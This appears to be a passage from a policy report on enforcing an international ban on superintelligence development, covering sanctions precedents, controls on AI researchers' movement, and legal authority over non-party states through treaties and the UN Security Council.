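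Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argued on this basis that most successful coercion should end at the threat stage. Morgan and colleagues counted 576 successes, of which 262 (45%) came at that stage, so their data support him only in part. But their dataset leaves out governments that gave up an idea before anyone threatened them publicly. It is also easy to overcount the successes of threats, because a government that never wanted a programme can look as if a threat deterred it.

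Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) tested whether sanctions work against nuclear weapons programmes, using data on countries from 1950 to 2000. In the late 1970s, the US Congress passed laws that made such sanctions much more likely. Miller found that sanctions since then had failed to stop programmes already under way but had deterred states that depended on the United States from starting them. Brown University's profile of Miller reports that nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since. Other things also changed in those years, including wider NPT membership, but reviewers in an ISSF roundtable on his later book found the evidence that sanctions played a role convincing.

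Nuclear programmes already under way can be an exception. Miller (2014) concludes in his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, that a credible threat of sanctions can stop such a programme if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of being sanctioned. He bases this on the cases of Taiwan and Pakistan.

For a ban on ASI, Miller's findings mean that the threat of sanctions should come before a government has spent heavily on a forbidden project. A country with a working laboratory, such as France, is closer to starting a programme than one that has only ordered chips.

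### India and Pakistan after 1998

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998. An American law, the Glenn Amendment, required sanctions on any state that tested a nuclear weapon, other than the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT. The United States ended most aid to India, stopped arms sales and opposed World Bank loans. It hoped to dissuade Pakistan from testing and to get both countries to sign the test-ban treaty. Pakistan tested 17 days after India's first explosion, despite American threats and offers of aid.

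India raised about $4.2 billion that summer by selling bonds to Indians living abroad, so it had little need to evade the sanctions. Pakistan was much poorer and came close to defaulting on its debts. This also alarmed the US government, which had stopped opposing an international rescue loan by the end of the year. American farmers also wanted to keep selling wheat to Pakistan, so Congress exempted farm exports about two months after the tests. The United States lifted most of the remaining sanctions in September 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. Neither country gave up its weapons or signed the treaty, though neither has tested a weapon since.

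The penalty was automatic and public, as the middle-power proposal recommends, but it failed against two governments that thought their security was at stake. The sanctioning government began dismantling it within weeks. Before publishing a schedule of escalating sanctions, a coalition would need to know that its own farmers, banks and chip companies could tolerate the harshest ones.

### Iran

The United Nations first imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006 to stop it from enriching uranium. The most damaging measures came in 2012, when SWIFT cut off Iranian banks, the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, and the United States threatened foreign banks that handled oil payments. Iran's oil exports fell by about half and its currency lost more than half its value. Iran evaded some of the pressure by bartering oil for goods and disguising its tankers.

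In late 2014 Hufbauer judged the sanctions on Iran a marginal failure, though he thought the economic misery had helped elect a more moderate president and bring the country to negotiate. The nuclear agreement followed in July 2015. Iran is probably the best case for sanctions against a determined government, but the sanctions took almost nine years, during which it went from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000.

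The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Iran's oil exports collapsed again, then recovered as Chinese refineries bought oil that traders had relabelled as Malaysian. By 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in 2025.

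Miller argues in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) that the threat of sanctions works only if the target expects relief when it complies. Miller recommends that relief be prompt, with export credits if necessary, and that presidents consult Congress early so that their successors are less likely to undo a deal. A coalition could go further and make penalties end automatically once inspectors certified that a project had stopped. Either superpower could still break that rule, but its partners would see it do so.

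### North Korea

Sanctions on North Korea had a similar aim and did far more damage to trade. After the country's first nuclear test in 2006, the United Nations banned the sale of arms and luxury goods to it. In 2016 and 2017 the UN banned most of the country's main exports, including coal, seafood and textiles, and capped its oil imports. Recorded exports fell by about 90% between 2016 and 2018.

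North Korea's government survived sanctions by moving coal and oil between ships at sea, sending workers abroad and stealing cryptocurrency. It later sold shells to Russia, which in 2024 vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that tracked sanctions evasion. North Korea carried out six nuclear tests and still has its weapons.

The sanctions did matter to Kim Jong Un. When he met Donald Trump in Hanoi in 2019, he offered to close part of his main nuclear complex if the United Nations lifted the newest sanctions. But he did not offer to disarm, and the talks failed. Sanctions can get a government to negotiate without making it give up what it considers essential to its survival.

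### Russia since 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, removed major Russian banks from SWIFT and stopped selling it advanced chips. They wanted to weaken its war effort and, if possible, end the invasion. The rouble lost more than a third of its value within two weeks but had recovered by the end of April. Russia's economy shrank slightly in 2022, then grew by about 4% in each of the next two years, helped by military spending.

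Russia found new customers and suppliers. By early 2023, China and India were taking nearly 75% of its crude oil exports, up from 26% in 2021. Felbermayr and colleagues cite estimates that closer trade with China, India and Turkey may have given Russia a net gain. Western goods also arrived through third countries. EU exports to Kyrgyzstan rose about tenfold between 2021 and 2023, far more than its small economy could use. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that for most of 2023, Russia's imports of goods with military uses were only about 10% below their earlier level, though Russia often paid much more for them.

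Secondary sanctions narrowed these routes for a time. In December 2023 the United States threatened to cut off foreign banks that financed Russia's military suppliers. Chinese and Turkish banks began refusing payments. In March 2024 China's exports to Russia were about 16% lower than a year earlier, but the sanctions did not make Russia withdraw from Ukraine.

The effect of sanctions on Russia depends heavily on China. If China joined a ban and enforced the rules, Russia would lose its largest supplier, which the Western coalition never managed to cut off.

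### How a list can move non-members

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has led many countries to change their laws without imposing sanctions itself. The G7 governments set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it has about 40 members. It assesses non-members as well as members, and puts countries with weak controls on a "grey list" until they complete an agreed plan. The worst go on a "black list".

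The FATF's listings work mainly through private banks, which ask more questions about payments to a listed country or avoid the country altogether. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 IMF working paper that going on the grey list reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Other researchers have found much smaller effects. In 2000 and 2001 the FATF named 23 countries and territories as uncooperative, including Russia, and all had reformed enough to leave the list by 2006.

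The UAE is not a member of the FATF in its own right. After the FATF put it on the grey list in March 2022, the UAE increased fines and prosecutions, and it left the list in February 2024. Pakistan took more than four years to complete 34 required actions, which included prosecuting leaders of armed groups that its security services had long tolerated.

A coalition could copy the Financial Action Task Force's black list by publishing a list of countries that refused to let inspectors into large data centres. Banks and insurers would then have a commercial reason to avoid projects there, even in countries that had not joined the ban. This would mainly put pressure on states that want foreign investment. Iran and North Korea have been on the Task Force's list for years, and a government that paid for a secret project from its own budget could ignore the banks.

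### Which holdouts are exposed

If the United States and China acted together, each of the six possible holdouts would be exposed to at least one of them.

| State | Exposure to the United States | Exposure to China | Prospects for sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Chips, defence and currencies tied to the dollar | Large oil customer | Good, especially as a threat |
| India | Largest export market | Machinery, electronics and drug ingredients | Fair, but nationalism could outweigh the cost |
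| France | Chips, dollar finance and the American market | Moderate trade | Fair for companies, uncertain for the state |
| Russia | Little left to cut | About a third of trade | Poor without China, better with it |
| North Korea | Almost none | Over 95% of trade | Poor unless China cut off food and fuel |

The Gulf states most resemble the countries that Miller found sanctions could deter. India has resisted pressure over a matter of national status before, but its economy now depends much more on exports than it did in 1998.

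French companies may be easier to pressure than the French government. In 2018 the oil company Total left a large gas project in Iran because of American sanctions, although the French government opposed them and European law prohibited firms from complying. Suppliers and investors of the French AI company Mistral might likewise leave a forbidden project. Trade sanctions on France itself would be much harder to impose, because single-market rules would prevent other EU countries from joining in.

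China could probably do more damage to North Korea than all the other states together. It has avoided doing so because it fears the government would collapse and refugees would cross the border. China would still have that fear if it joined a ban.

### Sanctions are slower than training runs

Successful sanctions in Hufbauer's data lasted 4.4 years on average, and failed ones lasted 8.5. About half the cases Morgan and colleagues collected ended within a year, but many of those were minor disputes. A holdout with 10,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in four months, while one with 1,000 would need about three years. Sanctions could hardly stop the four-month run once it had begun, but they might have time to affect the three-year run.

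A single run of that size is unlikely to produce ASI, so the whole project might take much longer. Sanctions would be most useful while the holdout still needed foreign money, machines or staff. A coalition that waited for proof of a large training run would have lost most of that time. This is a strong argument for triggering the first sanctions early, when a state buys unregistered chips or refuses inspectors.

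### If a state expects to win everything

Sanctions change a government's decision only if the harm they do outweighs what it expects to gain by refusing. Felbermayr and colleagues suggest that governments imposing sanctions may have underestimated how much their targets valued the issue at stake. Few issues could be worth more than superintelligence to a government that believed it could control it.

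The calculation can be written as follows:

Carry on if: chance of success × value of success > yearly cost of sanctions × years under them

Suppose again that a government values success at ten years of national output, and that it expects the project to last two years. If sanctions cost it 5% of output a year, the total is a tenth of a year's output, and the project is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 1%. An embargo costing 20% a year would raise that threshold only to 4%. If the embargo would also last eight more years after a failure, the threshold would be about 17%. The figures are invented, but they show why the expected length of a penalty can matter more than its severity.

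Promising to lift sanctions once a state complies conflicts with Miller's advice. The coalition needs that promise to make a state stop, but it also makes trying to build superintelligence less risky. A government that could end the embargo by admitting inspectors after a failed attempt would not expect eight more years of it. The coalition could reduce the conflict by lifting trade sanctions quickly and restricting chips for much longer.

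Severe sanctions can also make a government hurry. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off oil to Japan, which bought about 80% of its oil from America and had reserves for perhaps two years. Japan's leaders concluded that they had to seize oil in South-East Asia before the reserves ran out, and attacked Pearl Harbor in December. A holdout under embargo might skip safety tests to finish before its chips wore out or its money ran out. The coalition would then have to reduce the project's chance of success directly, by denying the holdout chips or disrupting the project.

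### Early signs of failure

As with chips, rising trade through neighbours is usually the first sign of leakage. Exports to Kyrgyzstan, for example, surged visibly within months of the invasion of Ukraine. Monitors could check whether a neighbour was importing more than it could plausibly use and exporting the same goods to the holdout.

Prices can also show that sanctions are weakening. Russian crude sold for over $30 a barrel less than the international benchmark in January 2023, but only about $15 less by the end of the year, as traders found ships and buyers outside Western control. Another bad sign would be coalition members asking for exemptions, as happened in the wheat trade with Pakistan.

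Sanctions can also hurt a country without stopping the project they target. Governments can protect favoured companies, as Felbermayr and colleagues note, and would probably protect an ASI project first. If a holdout's imports and wages fell while its data centres used more electricity and kept hiring, the coalition would be making the population poorer without slowing the work.

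## Controlling the movement of AI researchers

A holdout under sanctions could still try to recruit AI researchers. A ban would leave many skilled researchers without the work they knew best, and a holdout could offer them money, chips and the chance to continue it. Because few people know how to advance frontier AI, even a handful of recruits could matter.

Chipmaking provides a recent example of how much one person can matter. Liang Mong-song, a former research director at TSMC, moved to Samsung and in 2017 became co-chief executive of SMIC. Many in the industry credit him with much of SMIC's progress since then. But SMIC already had thousands of engineers and imported machines. A researcher who joined a holdout that lacked a large computing cluster could do much less.

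### How many people a coalition would have to watch

In 2025 Scher and colleagues made rough estimates of how many people have relevant skills.

| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Probably hundreds | Common belief in the field, and a guess of under 150 by David Luan, who headed an Amazon AI laboratory |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | About 5,000 | Names credited on six models, plus an allowance for other companies |
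| People who attend the top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Attendance estimates |
| Employees of the main chip companies | About 1 million | Company headcounts |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | Users of a model-sharing website and students of a popular online course |

The credits on the six models add up to 2,708 names, including 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5. Scher and colleagues raised the total to 5,000 because companies such as Anthropic and xAI do not publish comparable lists. The number is probably higher now, since the leading companies have kept hiring.

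The estimate of the core group is the least certain. Luan was guessing how many people he would trust "with a giant dollar amount of compute". That trust depends on proven experience, which others could acquire. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that nobody on the team behind its V2 model had returned from abroad. India, France or Russia could probably train its own experts too, though a few experienced recruits would save it time and help it avoid failed training runs.

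A holdout could probably afford such recruits. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few researchers packages worth more than $100 million over several years. At $10 million a year each, 150 people would cost $1.5 billion a year, about as much as North Korea's hackers stole from Bybit. Few researchers would move to Pyongyang at any salary, but Paris and Abu Dhabi already attract foreign AI staff. Movement controls would therefore matter most if the holdout were a country where researchers want to live.

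### What the draft treaty would forbid and monitor

The MIRI draft would restrict support for banned research more than it would restrict travel. Members could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research, or supply it with controlled tools and chips. Scher and colleagues made this prohibition broad so that nobody could evade it by splitting a project among countries. For example, it would cover a company in one country that hired someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

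The MIRI Technical Governance Team wants these obligations to apply to people abroad, so that a researcher who moved to a non-party state to do forbidden work would still risk arrest. How far a government can lawfully punish conduct abroad is a separate question. The team would also discourage people with sensitive knowledge from visiting rogue states, as the US government already does with staff at some research offices.

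Each member would need an agency that kept in touch with researchers whose work came close to the forbidden areas. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had done such research and monitor where they worked. They would also place auditors in organisations such as former AI laboratories.

A researcher's own government could oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct, but its presence might keep researchers from speaking freely. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, United Nations inspectors had the right to question Iraqi scientists in private, but few scientists agreed to talk without an official or a tape recorder in the room.

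The draft would provide asylum, travel papers and safe transit for people who wanted to report a violation and for their families. American law has precedents. A 1949 act let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors and their immediate families a year, and a 1992 act offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. A coalition could use similar visas to draw researchers away from a holdout's project. It would then have to exempt scientists from any visa ban on the holdout, or it would trap the people it most wanted to leave.

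### What the United States already restricts

American export law covers knowledge as well as goods. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's country, known as a "deemed export", and may require a licence. The rule exempts permanent residents of the United States and published research, so it leaves out many of the foreign researchers at American laboratories and most of the academic literature on AI.

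The October 2022 chip controls also required "US persons" (citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, and anyone in the United States) to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if the work involved no American goods. Within days, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies.

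The rule worked quickly because most of these people had careers, homes or relatives in the United States. Someone determined to continue could still give up American citizenship, as Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, later did. If both superpowers and their allies adopted the same rule for AI research, researchers would have far fewer countries to choose from, but a holdout could still offer them citizenship.

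### China's travel restrictions

China controls departures more directly. In May 2026, government agencies began requiring top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported that companies also asked leading researchers to hand over their passports, a practice that began at DeepSeek.

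New Chinese border rules took effect on 15 September. According to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export* (2026), China can bar people from leaving if they break its technology-trade rules and endanger industrial or technological security. It can also bar people from leaving for six months to three years after they return if they committed crimes abroad that endangered national security. Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) describes the rules more broadly, as applying to anyone whom officials consider a potential threat to technology security. China's internet regulator said ordinary travellers had nothing to fear.

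Later that month, the government reportedly extended the approval requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives. Officials expect to add more names to the list, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which summarises another Bloomberg report. 吳's *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (2026) points out that the requirement covers even short holidays but is not a complete travel ban. China already had similar limits for nuclear scientists, important university researchers and executives of state companies.

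China adopted these controls to keep technology from foreign rivals, especially the United States. Part of the background was Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots. Beijing blocked the purchase in April. If China joined a ban, it could use the same controls to keep its researchers from working for a holdout, and would need few new laws.

The same system would make it harder to expose Chinese cheating. An engineer who needs permission to travel cannot easily reach a country that offers asylum, and one whose children also need permission has more to lose by speaking. The MIRI draft forbids governments from restricting the movement of whistleblowers or their families in retaliation, but Beijing could describe any refusal to let them travel as a routine security measure. Before relying on reports from inside Chinese laboratories, American negotiators would probably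 want China to relax its travel rules for families.

Travel restrictions can also drive people to leave before the restrictions apply to them. Bloomberg's report suggests that ambitious Chinese researchers may now leave early in their careers, before officials consider them important. If a coalition debated exit bans in public for a year, researchers in every member state could react the same way.

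### Paying Soviet weapons scientists to stay

Governments have also tried to remove scientists' reasons for leaving. State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, and Western governments feared that unpaid weapons experts would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq or North Korea. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia therefore agreed in 1992 to create the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research.

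Between 1994 and 2012, the Center spent more than $860 million and supported about 74,000 people on 2,760 or so projects, according to the National Academies Press' *International Science and Technology Center*. That is less than $12,000 per person over the whole period, including equipment and overheads. *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day, tax-free, when the average Russian wage was about $4 a day.

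The best evidence that the payments worked is a survey of more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty Russian institutes. Deborah Ball of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the sociologist Theodore Gerber asked them whether they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. About 21% said they would, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture Ball gave in 2004. The share was 12% among scientists who had received Western grants and 25% among those who had applied without success or never applied.

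The difference may exaggerate the effect of the grants. Scientists who won them may already have had better prospects at home or closer ties to the West. Russia's atomic energy ministry kept the researchers out of its institutes, so the survey missed many of the people who knew most about nuclear weapons. The Center's own programme also paid for the study. Scientists who said they would consider a job might not have taken it.

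Few scientists are known to have gone, though nobody has a reliable count. In late 1992, before the Center had funded any projects, Russian officials stopped dozens of missile specialists at a Moscow airport as they were leaving for North Korea. In 2011 the IAEA reported that a foreign expert had worked in Iran from 1996 to 2002 and had probably helped Iran with explosives research relevant to a bomb. News reports identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet weapons scientist, who said he had worked only on making tiny diamonds.

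The Center's reach was also limited. In 2000, American-funded projects employed about 6,500 senior weapons scientists, out of an estimated 30,000 to 75,000. Three-quarters of those employed worked on the projects for four and a half months or less that year, and auditors had no right to ask what they did the rest of the time. GAO found that four military biology institutes had never applied for money. The Russian government had to approve every proposal, so the scheme could not reach people the government wanted to keep hidden.

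A related US Department of Energy programme shows how such payments can come to serve other purposes. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined projects that had paid about 6,450 people and found that more than half had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. At least 972 were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. Officials at ten institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. A fund for former AI researchers could similarly end up training new experts whom a holdout might later hire.

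Experts could also spread their knowledge without moving. Parrish and Robinson (2000) observed that the danger had shifted from scientists who emigrated to foreigners who came to study. In 1998 Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on security grounds. The MIRI draft covers teaching for this reason, but a course on medical AI may use many of the same methods as one on general-purpose models.

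Russia hosted the Center until 2015 but eventually withdrew from it. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* links the withdrawal to the declining political influence of Russian scientists. Russia now accuses the Center of helping to develop biological weapons, an accusation that ISTC's *Fact Sheet* calls "patently false". A coalition would face the same risk if it paid researchers in a country whose government might later turn against the ban.

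### What a similar scheme would cost for AI

Paying 5,000 AI researchers $500,000 each per year would cost $2.5 billion, about fifty times the Center's average yearly spending. That is still less than 2% of Nvidia's annual sales, so a coalition led by the United States and China could afford it. A holdout would also have to offer more money to recruit researchers who received these payments.

Financial support would reduce the number of possible recruits, but not to zero. If the Russian percentages applied to 5,000 AI researchers, about 1,250 would consider working for a hostile state without support, and about 600 would with it, which is still three times the size of DeepSeek's V3 team. The real shares might be much lower, because AI researchers have far better prospects than Russian physicists had in the 1990s. But some researchers might leave because they believed in the work, and a salary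 for a different job would not satisfy them.

### A. Q. Khan

The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan held an ordinary job when he caused the most damaging case of nuclear knowledge leaving a country. In 1972 he began working in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium with centrifuges. His employer gave him secret German designs to translate. After India's nuclear test in 1974, he offered his help to Pakistan's prime minister, and at the end of 1975 he went home with copied designs and a list of suppliers.

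Pakistan could make weapons-grade uranium by the early 1980s. From the late 1980s until 2003, Khan's network supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, so technology stolen by one employee reached three more countries.

The Dutch authorities had warnings about Khan. Frits Veerman, who shared an office with him, reported his suspicions, but managers did not act on them and Veerman later lost his job. Officials had Khan moved to less sensitive work but did not arrest him. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister at the time, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to leave Khan alone so it could follow his activities. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons.

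A list of the 150 best centrifuge experts would not have included Khan. He mattered because he could read and copy the designs. A coalition would therefore need to watch famous researchers and also control access to training code and experiment records, which an AI employee could carry on a small drive. Veerman's experience also supports the draft's protection for whistleblowers, though protection does little if officials ignore their reports.

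Khan still needed equipment, and Pakistan bought much of it from European companies, often legally, because export controls did not yet adequately cover centrifuge parts. If those companies had refused to sell, his designs would have been much less useful. Anyone who stole AI methods would likewise need chips to use them.

### The right to leave

Khan was a foreigner going home, so the Netherlands could have kept him only by arresting him or barring his departure. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, gives everyone the freedom to leave any country, including their own. A government may limit that freedom only by law, and only where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or other people's rights. The United States is a party to the covenant. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

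The United Nations committee that interprets the covenant said in 1999 that limits must be proportionate and as mild as possible. For example, a state may not stop people from leaving merely because they know state secrets, a situation close to that of AI researchers. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar view under European law in 2006, when it ruled against Russia for refusing a passport to Bartik, a former aerospace engineer who wanted to visit his sick father in Germany. The court noted that he could have passed on secrets without travelling.

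Supporters of a ban could reply that ASI might kill everyone, a far greater danger than the loss of most state secrets. That would justify stronger measures if they were needed, but a government would still have to explain why milder rules would not be enough. It could forbid work on ASI anywhere, require researchers to report foreign job offers, and stop a particular researcher only if it had evidence that they were about to join a forbidden project. A court could review each order, and the order could expire after a fixed time.

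Time limits on researchers' travel restrictions usually make sense because secrets become outdated, but a ban would weaken this argument. If most research stopped, the best methods of 2026 might still be the best ten years later. Researchers would forget details, but their knowledge could stay dangerous for longer than a government could fairly stop them from leaving the country.

Preventing people from leaving can also turn them into the enemies a government fears. In 1950 American officials accused the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen of communist sympathies and took away his security clearance. When he tried to return to China, they kept him in the United States for five years, partly so that his knowledge would become outdated. He left in 1955 and went on to lead China's missile programme.

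General exit bans therefore seem a poor choice for a coalition that includes democracies. They would punish thousands of people for a move that few intend to make, and would discourage researchers from talking openly to the agency monitoring them. Researchers might support narrower controls, since most of the Russian scientists in Ball and Gerber's survey approved of limits on the right of weapons researchers to work abroad.

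### When research can cross borders without the researcher

The European court's point about secrets applies even more to AI. Most AI developers already use chips in distant data centres, so an expert could help a holdout from home. The draft would make this illegal, but a government could detect it only through payments, messages or informants. A holdout that wanted to hide its project might accept occasional advice by video call but keep its main cluster offline, since every connection to a foreign adviser could reveal the work.

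Many useful methods are already public. The United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon until 1996, but supporters of the program PGP printed its code in a book, sent the book abroad and scanned it back into a computer. A coalition could not recall published AI papers either. Controls on researchers would mainly protect what companies have kept secret, such as how they prepare data, which reinforcement learning methods work and which expensive experiments failed. That knowledge could save a holdout a lot of computing. Because it depends partly on practice, it should fade in people who stop using it, so funding jobs for researchers would help the coalition most in the first few years of a ban.

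AI systems already do a growing share of research at the leading laboratories, and they could reduce the value of this knowledge. A holdout could have a downloaded model write code, run experiments and diagnose failures. If AI could replace experienced researchers, a holdout would have less need to recruit, and its progress would depend mainly on chips. If AI still needed expert direction, a dozen good researchers might do work that once took two hundred, and each researcher who moved to a holdout would matter more.

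Either change would make employment records less useful as a warning. A coalition would probably notice if two hundred former colleagues stopped answering its agencies and turned up in one foreign city, but it could easily miss a dozen people who had retired, changed fields or taken consulting work. It would therefore be unwise to loosen its chip controls just because it believed it knew where the researchers were.

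## Finding legal authority over states that never agreed

Chip controls, sanctions and limits on recruitment would put pressure on a state that had never accepted the ban. Under international law, a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so a holdout that trained a forbidden model would not be violating the treaty. The coalition would need another legal basis for acting against it, or would have to keep to measures that any state may take for any reason. Legal authority matters in practice because sanctions depend on judges, bankers and customs officers in dozens of countries, many of whom will not act without it.

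### What a treaty can do about outsiders

Under Article 34 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates no duties or rights for a state outside it without that state's consent. Article 35 requires the state to accept any duty expressly and in writing, while Article 36 presumes that it accepts a right unless it indicates otherwise. A coalition could therefore offer a holdout supervised access to chips, but could not oblige it to admit inspectors. The United States, France and India have never joined the convention, but courts generally treat these articles as binding on all states.

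A government that disliked the treaty might still accept one of its duties in writing, such as the limit on training. Under Article 37, the coalition could then change that duty only with the government's consent, unless they had agreed otherwise. Better algorithms would force the coalition to keep lowering its limits, so the written acceptance would need to cover future limits too.

A public promise can have a similar effect. In 1974 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, held that France was legally bound by its announcements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. France had refused to take part in the case. The court looked for a clear intention to be bound, so a vague statement of support for AI safety would not be enough.

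The MIRI draft obliges its parties to assist, or not impede, action against outside projects, but this duty binds only those parties. It could stop one member from shielding a holdout, but it gives nobody a right to enter the holdout's territory. The version on the book's website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also presumes that unauthorised development above its limits aims at ASI. That presumption has no force outside the treaty, so the coalition would have to prove its case. The drafters acknowledge that they are not well versed in international law.

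Other treaties put pressure on states that haven't joined them. Parties to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 promise to make appropriate efforts, consistent with the UN Charter, to keep anyone from acting against its principles in Antarctica. The UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995 reserves fishing in managed areas of the high seas for states that join the regional fisheries body or agree to apply its rules. Members of that body must also take lawful steps to deter other states' ships from undermining those rules. In the 1990s the body that manages Atlantic tuna told its members to stop importing bluefin from Belize, Honduras and Panama, whose ships were ignoring its limits. Panama joined in 1998, and the body later lifted the ban on Panamanian bluefin.

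Only part of this model would carry over to AI. Nobody owns the high seas, and the law of the sea already obliged fishing states to cooperate in conserving stocks there. Even so, inspectors can board a foreign ship under the agreement only if its home state has joined. Data centres are on a state's own territory, and states have no comparable duty to cooperate over AI. The import ban is easier to copy because every state controls its own market, subject to trade law.

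### When the Security Council can bind everyone

Nearly every state has already agreed to obey the UN Security Council. Article 25 of the UN Charter requires all 193 members to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council has five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain) and ten elected ones. If it finds a threat to the peace under Article 39, Chapter VII allows it to order sanctions or authorise force. Its orders override members' other treaties. Each decision needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member.

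| Resolution | What the Council did | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 1172 (June 1998) | Demanded that India and Pakistan stop nuclear tests, called on them to end their weapons programmes and urged them to join the NPT | Did not invoke Chapter VII and imposed no penalties |
| 1373 (September 2001) | Told all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets | Binding |
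| 1540 (April 2004) | Told all states to pass laws and export controls that keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors | Binding |
| 1718 (October 2006) | Ordered North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons and told all states to impose sanctions | Binding |

UN Security Council Resolution 1718 is the best precedent for a ban. North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, but the Council still ordered it to follow the rules that apply to the treaty's parties. A similar resolution could order a holdout to obey the ban's training limits without joining. The Council adopted Resolution 1718 five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take four months on 10,000 H100s, so the Council can act well before one finishes. But North Korea ignored the order and kept testing.

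UN Security Council Resolution 1540 would be an incomplete model because it targets non-state actors, which it defines as those not acting under the lawful authority of any state. A similar resolution on AI would cover a rogue start-up but not a government laboratory, and perhaps not a company with a government licence. The Council would also have to address states' own projects.

Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, which made much of a 1999 treaty against terrorist financing binding on all states. Only four states had ratified the treaty by then. The Council could do the same with parts of a superintelligence ban that had few members, if none of the five permanent members vetoed the resolution.

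That condition makes France, Russia and Britain more important than their computing power suggests. Of the six possible holdouts discussed earlier, the Council could bind India, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and North Korea. The other two, France and Russia, could each veto any measure against themselves. When a veto blocks the Council, the General Assembly can act under a 1950 procedure called Uniting for Peace, but it can only recommend measures.

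The draft on the book's website would give all five permanent members of the UN Security Council seats on a 15-member executive council. The later draft by Scher and colleagues would limit the council to two of them, which would give the other three less reason to support the ban at the United Nations.

### The Council's meeting on AI in September 2026

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and its second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). On 23 September 2026 it held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that France, which held the presidency that month, called the meeting and had its foreign minister chair it.

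The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Security Council members that the dangers were "real and imminent", according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). He asked for a shared system for reporting AI incidents and for agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as one against using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways to verify states' commitments. Xinhua's summary of the speeches, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), mentions no proposal to ban ASI and no resolution.

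The American representative, Michael Kratsios, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Xinhua's Chinese-language report adds that he said rapid progress was not a reason to pause. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reported the president's view the same day. According to *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026), China is more open to international oversight if it happens within the United Nations. Washington would presumably veto a binding limit on training as long as it holds its present position.

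France argued that AI is the Council's business because it makes it easier to obtain expertise useful for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons. This fits the Council's past practice, since its members declared in 1992 that the spread of weapons of mass destruction threatens peace. But France's argument would not cover a laboratory that had no interest in weapons and lost control of its system. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026), published two weeks before the meeting, calls the implications of AI for Article 39 underdeveloped and says the permanent members lack the consensus to create a Council body for AI.

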